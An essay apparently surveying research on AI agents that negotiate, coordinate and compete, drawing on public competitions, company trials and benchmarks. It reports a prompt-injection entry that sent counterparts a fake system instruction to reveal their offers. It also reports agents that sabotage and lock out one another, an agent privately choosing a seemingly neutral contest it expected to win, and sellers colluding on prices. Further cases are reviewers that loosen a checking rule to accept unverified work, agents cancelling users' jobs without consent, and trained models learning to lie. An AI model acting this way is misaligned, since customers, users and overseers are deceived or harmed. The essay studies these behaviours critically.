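Researchers wrote the agents' instructions in those experiments. In February 2025, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invited the public to write them, in a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The preprint, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), describes more than 180,000 negotiations over the whole competition, with 197 entrants in the final round. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between agents came from the prompts.

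Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Only the price was at issue in the chair sale, while the other two negotiations had several issues that the parties could trade against one another. The organisers scored how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how few messages they needed, and how satisfied the other agent was afterwards. In the rental and job negotiations, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and got 500 if there was no deal.

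Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning how far it told the agent to be friendly, show empathy and understand the other side's needs without judging them. The researchers also measured dominance, which is roughly how assertively an agent pursues its own interests. They found the following:

- Warm agents reached deals more often in all kinds of talks.
- In the talks about several issues, warm agents earned more points overall and created more joint value.
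- Among talks that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and the joint value was no longer significantly higher.
- Dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal.

Warmth therefore raised agents' scores because it prevented failed talks. Suppose a cold agent reaches a deal six times out of ten and earns 2,000 points from each. If each failure is worth 500 points, it averages 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 500 = 1,400. A warm agent that earns only 1,800 per deal but reaches one nine times out of ten averages 1,670. If a failure were worth 1,500 points instead, the cold agent would average 1,800 and the warm one 1,770. Whether warmth raises an agent's average depends on the outside option, which the organisers had made poor.

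In some settings, a player whose proposals are often rejected can still do well. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several language models and a set of statistical programs played the same multiplayer bargaining games. The statistical programs gained the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. The games were dynamic, so a player whose proposal had failed could presumably try again.

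Entrants also chose how warm to make their agents, so those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other respects. The main analysis controlled only for dominance. A stronger test would add the same friendly instructions to a random half of the prompts.

### Warmth as a way of extracting value

A press release from MIT Sloan (2026), the business school where some of the organisers work, describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to put rapport above everything else and behave like a therapist rather than a negotiator, but also to use what it learned from listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving the other side satisfied.

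The two halves of that prompt don't conflict, because warmth in this competition is a manner of dealing with people. An agent can ask a landlord sympathetically why he needs a tenant by March, and he will probably tell it. A cooperative agent would then consider his reason when deciding what to offer, whereas the therapist uses it to work out how much he would pay to avoid an empty flat. The landlord hears the same questions from both, and since both listen to him and reach a deal, he may be equally pleased with either, so his satisfaction can't be used to distinguish them.

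Lead author Michelle Vaccaro compares this result with the success of "nice" strategies in Axelrod's tournaments. But those strategies never defected first, which limited what they could do to their partners, whereas a warm prompt does not limit how much the agent may take.

In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as saying that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal. A party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side is cold. If warmth is only a means of keeping people in the talks, a designer has no reason to make an agent warm towards those who can't leave. To test this, one could pair some agents with counterparts who can't leave and let designers revise the agents' prompts. Agents whose designers cared about the other side for its own sake should stay warm.

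Another successful entry, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction, asking it to list its offers from the opening one to its best and final one and promising that the answer would stay hidden. Many agents complied. This technique, called prompt injection, works because language models are built to follow instructions. Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the other side's satisfaction.

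The agent that earned the most points in the multi-issue negotiations was prompted to prepare before making an offer by working out its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities, and to keep this reasoning hidden. Its counterparts still reported the second-highest satisfaction. But they were judging a single encounter, without knowing what the agent had worked out about them, and no agent met the same counterpart often enough to learn how that counterpart used the information it was given.

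### Training a seller to earn more

Prompts can only direct abilities that a model already has. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a model to bargain for profit. The model sells one product to one of several buyers, each with a secret budget, and talks to each buyer in private. The buyers make the first offers. The model has too few messages to finish every conversation, so it must decide which buyers are worth pursuing.

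Liu and colleagues found that even the strongest general-purpose models fixed on the highest early bid instead of finding out who could pay most. The researchers trace this partly to the usual training on human ratings, which favours polite and agreeable answers and so leads models to make unnecessary concessions.

To address this, they trained only the seller, using reinforcement learning with a reward that a program can calculate from the result. The reward depends on the seller's surplus, which is the price minus its secret cost. The seller incurs a penalty if it proposes or accepts a price below that cost, and it also has to follow the rules of the exchange. During training, it began to open with high prices and to probe buyers for signs of a larger budget. By the end, it earned substantially more surplus than the leading general-purpose models, and it kept this advantage against buyers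 whose bargaining styles and budgets were not in its training.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gain both to finding better buyers and to bargaining harder with them. The two affect buyers differently. Suppose the product costs the seller 60. Buyer A has a budget of 80 and opens with the higher bid, while buyer B has a budget of 120 and opens low. An untrained seller stays with A and sells at 70, so each gains 10. If the seller finds B and they settle halfway between cost and budget, at 90, each gains 30. A loses its gain of 10, but the total gain rises from 20 to 60 because B values the product more. If the seller then learns to push B up to 110, it gains another 20, all of it from B, who is left with 10.

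The reward depends only on what the seller earns, so it does not distinguish between these two improvements. If invented rival offers raised the price, training would reinforce them too, unless the designer penalised lying separately. Piche and colleagues trained models to maximise their own rewards, and one of them learned to lie when lying raised its reward.

The training removed the agreeable habits that made the original model easy to bargain with. Even if the model's restraint had reflected a principle of fair pricing, rewarding it for surplus would have tended to weaken that too, so its earlier restraint is no guide to how the trained version will behave. Buyers' best protection is their ability to refuse, and they can also use trained agents of their own. An agent trained to save a buyer money would learn to open with a low offer and to hide a large budget when the seller probes for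 it. Some sales that would have benefited both sides would then fail, as in Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-bid game.

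## Trials in realistic settings: agents acting for different users

No real car changed hands in the car negotiations, but a few recent trials have used agents to sell people's own belongings, or to work on shared computers for users who wanted different things. Each agent in these trials represents someone, and the outcome often also affects people who have no agent in the trial.

### A market for employees' belongings

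Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran for its staff in December 2025. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee got $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting the employees.

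The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus runs was binding. Agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

Opus agents got better terms than Haiku agents. Among the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. In the mixed runs, employees with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku agents. Some of the price advantage may come from finding better trading partners rather than from bargaining harder with the same ones.

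In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent represented the seller and $38 when a Haiku agent did. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent pointed out that the tyres and a latch needed work, and it talked like a cowboy down on his luck, as its user had requested. The bike's faults and the buyer's need for it were the same in both runs, so they can't explain the $27 difference. A single pair of sales could differ by chance, but the averages show the same pattern.

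Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Sellers whose agents had these instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the gap. Buyers whose agents had these instructions did not pay less. Prompts mattered a great deal in the public negotiation competition, but there every agent ran on the same model and entrants wrote their prompts to win. Claude readily adopted the cowboy's manner, so it did follow instructions about style, but it may have been less ready to change which prices it would accept.

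Employees with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced and either end meant unfair to one side. Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. These averages alone don't show that people found the deals balanced, because an even split of 1s and 7s would also average 4. Employees also ranked their results from the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. With so few people, this difference could be chance, but a real preference could also go undetected. The employees saw all four results before ranking them. A customer in an ordinary market would see only one, and would have no reason to object to a poor deal without knowing it was poor.

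The participants were volunteers and colleagues, and one asked his agent to be nice because he would be trading with coworkers. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how the same agents would treat strangers or cope with a company that had designed its agent to exploit them.

### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

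The two department heads could each send an agent to negotiate, or they could both give their requests to one agent and let it decide. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In every scenario, several users wanted something in short supply, and either one coordinator served them all or each user had a separate agent. The separate agents could exchange messages in some trials but not others. The researchers are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

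The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best achievable outcome. The teams in it could exchange messages.

| Environment | What the users share | Coordinator | Team | Remedy that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Budget for running AI jobs overnight | 64 | 30 | A team lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Merge queue | Testing time before a software release | 92 | 81 | Telling the agents the order of priority |
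| Clinic | Appointments in a full calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day |
| Personal assistant | A group order or booking | About twice the team's rate | – | Blocking the order until the agent has read its messages |

In the API key environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each tell their agent about the deadlines for their jobs and what will happen if they miss them. This gives the agents reasons they can compare with each other, unlike the buyer and seller of the car. But many agents never act. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of 4 to 10 per cent in teams of 16. Adding a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, helped at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the coordinator.

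OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode on average. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. The score is the total value of the completed work, so an agent can raise it by cancelling another user's job without asking. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, presumably because more of the budget went to valuable jobs. A cooperative agent might cancel the same job, but it would first ask the owner or explain why another job was more urgent. Sonnet 5 also judged which actions had consent, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

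In the merge queue, four users each want a correction to go into shared software before a deadline, and there isn't time for all of them. The coordinator nearly always put the more valuable correction first, while teams did so in only 19 to 49 per cent of comparisons. The agents had not produced a ranking among themselves, but once Opus 5 agents knew the release manager's order of priority, they did about as well without a lead as a team with one. Sonnet 5 agents also had to be told that the last correction should be dropped.

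In the clinic, an agent can book an urgent patient only by moving someone with a routine appointment, who then needs a new one. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. When all the facts about a patient had arrived in one call, this accounted for 75 per cent of the patients they failed to book in time. A late booking is scored as a failure, which it is for a patient who can't wait, but an agent that leaves existing bookings alone may be giving weight to the patients who hold them. Messaging one another didn't help these agents either. Opus 5 teams that could send messages succeeded in 69.5 per cent of cases, compared with 81.0 per cent for teams that couldn't. Both kinds of team could read shared patient notes.

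Three instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. The instructions were not to replace a same-day visit with anything else, to act on information about a patient even if another caller supplied it, and to book before ending the call. The researchers describe giving these instructions only to teams, so a coordinator given them might also have improved.

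In the personal-assistant trials, one member of a group asked for something that affected the rest, such as an early meal because of a medication schedule. In 94 to 99 per cent of the team episodes that ended in an order or booking, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order or booking, but in only 47 to 67 per cent had it reached the text that the agent was working from. When the request was missing from that text, the agent honoured it in 19 to 36 per cent of cases, compared with 56 to 68 per cent when it was there. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order made no difference. When the order was blocked until the agent had read all its messages, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 73 per cent of the episodes they had previously failed, compared with 46 per cent when the episodes were simply run again. Many of the agents that ignored a request had not yet read it, though an observer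 might easily have taken them for pure bargainers.

The teams had other problems besides unread messages. In roughly two thirds to three quarters of team episodes, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request. In more than half of the Claude teams' episodes, at least one agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. Paliskara and colleagues do not show that either behaviour caused the teams' poorer results.

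The scripted users here describe their needs honestly, which gives the coordinator an advantage it might lose in practice. Real researchers who knew that a coordinator ranked jobs by urgency would have a motive to exaggerate, and the theory of cheap talk implies that the coordinator should then discount what they say. Most current systems are also built to satisfy one dominant user, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. Teams can also do badly for reasons other than conflicting interests. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code performed worse than one alone.

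### Three agents with incompatible tasks

The scenarios in *Worse Together* left room for compromise. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that left little room for it, prompted by something Anthropic had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. The researchers watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

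All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work, cut off one another's access and disguise what they were doing. Each had mistaken the effects of the others' instructions for hostility.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by four outcomes: force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; a truce that all three accepted; or no settlement. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were never settled. In many of the successful episodes, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide.

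The 98 per cent figure covers only how the episodes ended. In some Mythos runs, one agent won by force and then gave the others their access back. Giving back access is better evidence of a cooperative disposition than a truce between agents that could still hurt each other. An agent that has locked out its rivals has little to fear from them, so a pure bargainer would have kept control. But the agent's developer may have trained it to undo damage and to call in a human when instructions conflict, so it could restore access without considering whether the others' tasks mattered.

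### The contest that favoured its proposer

Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one episode, the agent working in the language Rust proposed an objective test that it expected Rust to win. In its private reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled", looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Rust version won, and the other two agents gave up their tasks as agreed.

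This is the strategic use of argument that Elster described, except that here the researchers could read the agent's reasoning. The other two agents saw only the proposal, like the head of forecasting when her colleague suggests dividing the capacity by number of users.

Performance can be a reasonable criterion whatever the agent's motive, since a fast program is useful to whoever runs it and an impartial person might have chosen the same test. But the agent picked the measures for their likely result, and that counts against it. Researchers could test how much this mattered by rerunning the episode with the same agent assigned to each language in turn, which nobody could do with Yale's admissions policy. If the agent proposed a speed test only when it had the fastest language, it would be choosing the principle to suit its task.

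The losing agents kept to an agreement that had turned out badly for them, as Gauthier's constrained maximiser would. But what they gave up belonged to their users. Suppose one user had asked for Go because it is the only programming language her staff know. Her reason has nothing to do with speed, so the contest could not account for it, and nobody asked her before her agent agreed to the rules. The agents that stopped and called for a human left the decision to people who could consider such reasons.

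### Facts that only one agent holds

Agents must also recognise when another agent knows something important. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a hidden profile, the task in which the students had failed to pool their facts. Each group had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. The other models scored between 17 and 36 per cent, although a single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

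Most groups did worse after discussion than they would have by guessing, which would have been right half of the time. The task, as Anthropic describes it, gave agents no reason to hide what they knew. As with the students, a group can fail to act on a good reason even when no one is bargaining for advantage.

Making agents trust each other more would not be a safe remedy. In another experiment, an agent had to choose routes and make similar decisions from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody had warned the agent about the lies, but it could detect them because the reports overlapped. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 per cent correct, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. A model that became more suspicious would do better here but worse in the hidden profile, where it has to believe a single member against the apparent consensus.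 An agent can treat a position as a claim only by checking the reason for it, and becoming more trusting or more suspicious is no substitute for that check.

### Sellers that keep prices high

When sellers agree on a price, buyers pay more but have no part in the agreement, whereas everyone with an interest in the hidden profile's outcome could belong to the group. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product, bought wholesale at 10, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

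This is a social dilemma among the sellers. Suppose 100 customers will each pay up to 20 and buy from whoever is cheapest. If three sellers all charge 20, they share a profit of 1,000 and get 333 each. A seller that charges slightly less attracts every customer and earns almost 1,000, but if the others retaliate by selling at cost, nobody earns anything afterwards. By the same calculation as for Grim, a seller should keep to the high price if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/3, or about 67 per cent. With eight sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5 per cent. The 1,000 that the sellers gain by cooperating comes entirely from the customers.

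When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone do not prove it. Competing sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price, just above 10, and copies of one model might arrive at the same price independently. Whether the matching is evidence of collusion depends on how far above cost the prices were, and Anthropic's account does not give those prices.

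Economists had studied this problem before language models. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that two simple learning programs, each seeing only past prices and its own profits, came to charge more than the competitive price. The programs also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Other researchers question whether such programs learn to coordinate or whether the high prices result from how they experiment. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that high prices appeared even with four firms.

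Calvano's programs needed about a million rounds to learn to collude. German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), and at that rate a million rounds would take 114 years. That paper finds that more advanced algorithms can sometimes learn to collude much faster. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of real markets in which German petrol stations' profit margins rose where two local competitors had both adopted pricing software, but not where only one had.

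Language models do not need long training to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) presents the work of Sara Fish and colleagues as a test of whether models collude without such training or instructions to do so. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that prices depended on how sellers used the model. Agents that set one price per round after seeing the full history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally revised a range of prices moved towards the competitive level. A seller could therefore get high prices by choosing what the agent sees, without asking it to collude.

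### Reviewers that stop checking

Agents can also harm outsiders by approving each other's work. Shi, Zhang and Yang studied this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), using a game that Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PROVE*. Over ten episodes, two agents each complete a task and then judge the other's result. They may accept a result only after receiving the complete record of how the other agent produced it. But the record is usually at least three times as long as all the messages an agent may send, so an agent that follows the rule must reject. Across ten models, both agents accepted without the record at some point in 93.6 per cent of runs.

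Each correct verdict earned a reward of 10, and the work was correct about 87 per cent of the time. Accepting work without checking it therefore earned an expected 8.7 per verdict, while rejecting it earned 1.3. Agents that followed the rule were repeatedly told they were wrong, wrote themselves notes that loosened the rule, and then accepted. The behaviour disappeared when the researchers erased the agents' memory between episodes, according to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita.

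"Collusion" here means only that both agents accept, whether or not they agreed to do so. The newspaper lists three ways this happened. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash agents mostly negotiated it openly. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually took the risk and the other followed. Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly came to accept separately, without communicating. Unlike the sellers, neither agent had to give up anything for the other, since accepting raised its expected reward whatever its partner did.

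Reward does not fully explain the collusion, however. When the researchers rewarded Gemini agents simply for accepting, their rate of collusion fell from 72 per cent to zero, although they still gained by breaking the rule. Rzeczpospolita suggests that the agents broke the rule only when they could tell themselves that doing so served its real purpose, a correct verdict. If so, they had considered what the rule was for but gave too little weight to the people relying on the check. Those people wanted evidence that the work was right, which a guess does not provide even if it is usually correct.

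Luo and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, by rewarding verdicts based on the required evidence. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted work without the record fell from 65 to 1 per cent. A trained agent also mostly refused to accept work without the record when its partner was untrained. It still accepted work when the complete record arrived, so it had not just learned to reject everything. The researchers tested it only in this game, where a program can check whether the record has arrived. Training a model to follow a rule that requires judgement about the evidence would be harder.

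### Copies of one model

Most of these trials use copies of the same model, which tend to make the same choice. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time. Similarity can also help sellers collude, since *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. In the example with three sellers, a seller that values the next round half as much as the present one is below the 67 per cent threshold and will cut its price.

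Good behaviour among copies may be equally fragile. Donmez (2026) reports in *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* that the start-up put ten agents in each of five simulated societies. Claude agents living only with one another committed no crimes, but in a society of mixed models they turned to theft and coercion. This is a company's account of its own simulation, and one society of each kind is very little evidence. Still, it is a reason not to assume that Mythos 5 agents would reach as many truces with another company's agents, which might not recognise an apology or return the access they had seized.

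Models from other companies also collude. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, reports strong signs of illegal price fixing by models from several companies. The share of games with such signs ranged from 19 per cent for one version of xAI's Grok to 75 per cent for another. OpenAI's o3 scored the games and was also one of the models scored, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

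The people in most of these trials are also simulated, and scripted patients and customers don't complain afterwards, take their business elsewhere or sue. Trials lasting hours or a week can't show whether users who kept losing would notice, switch to another agent or tell their own agent to lie.

### People outside the agreement

Suppose the finance director asks two department heads' agents to check each other's requests before she releases the 20 per cent in reserve. Each agent treats the other's position as a claim, finds the reasons for it good and approves the request in full. But a third department, which has no agent in the exchange, needed part of the reserve to repair the payroll system. A disposition to cooperate with other agents doesn't help this department, and may hurt it if the agents become reluctant to refuse each other.

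Telling agents that an action harms others may not deter them. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, offered agents a way to collude secretly in a game of deception and in a version of Cleanup. The agents used it when it gave them an advantage, even though it was described to them as unfair and harmful to others.

Training for cooperation can make the problem worse. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face (Anderson, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents contributed substantially to their readiness to defer to one another. Competitive training is also risky. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model lied and formed illegal cartels in a business simulation. Anthropic attributed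 this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. A later model trained without either did not show the behaviour.

A cartel's members can keep their promises and treat one another fairly, which makes the cartel more stable. To treat customers cooperatively, a seller's agent has to ask whether it could justify the price to them, even though they are not in the channel and have made no demand. The agents in the trials mostly had no instruction to do this, and the sellers' agents were told to maximise profit, which gave them a reason not to.
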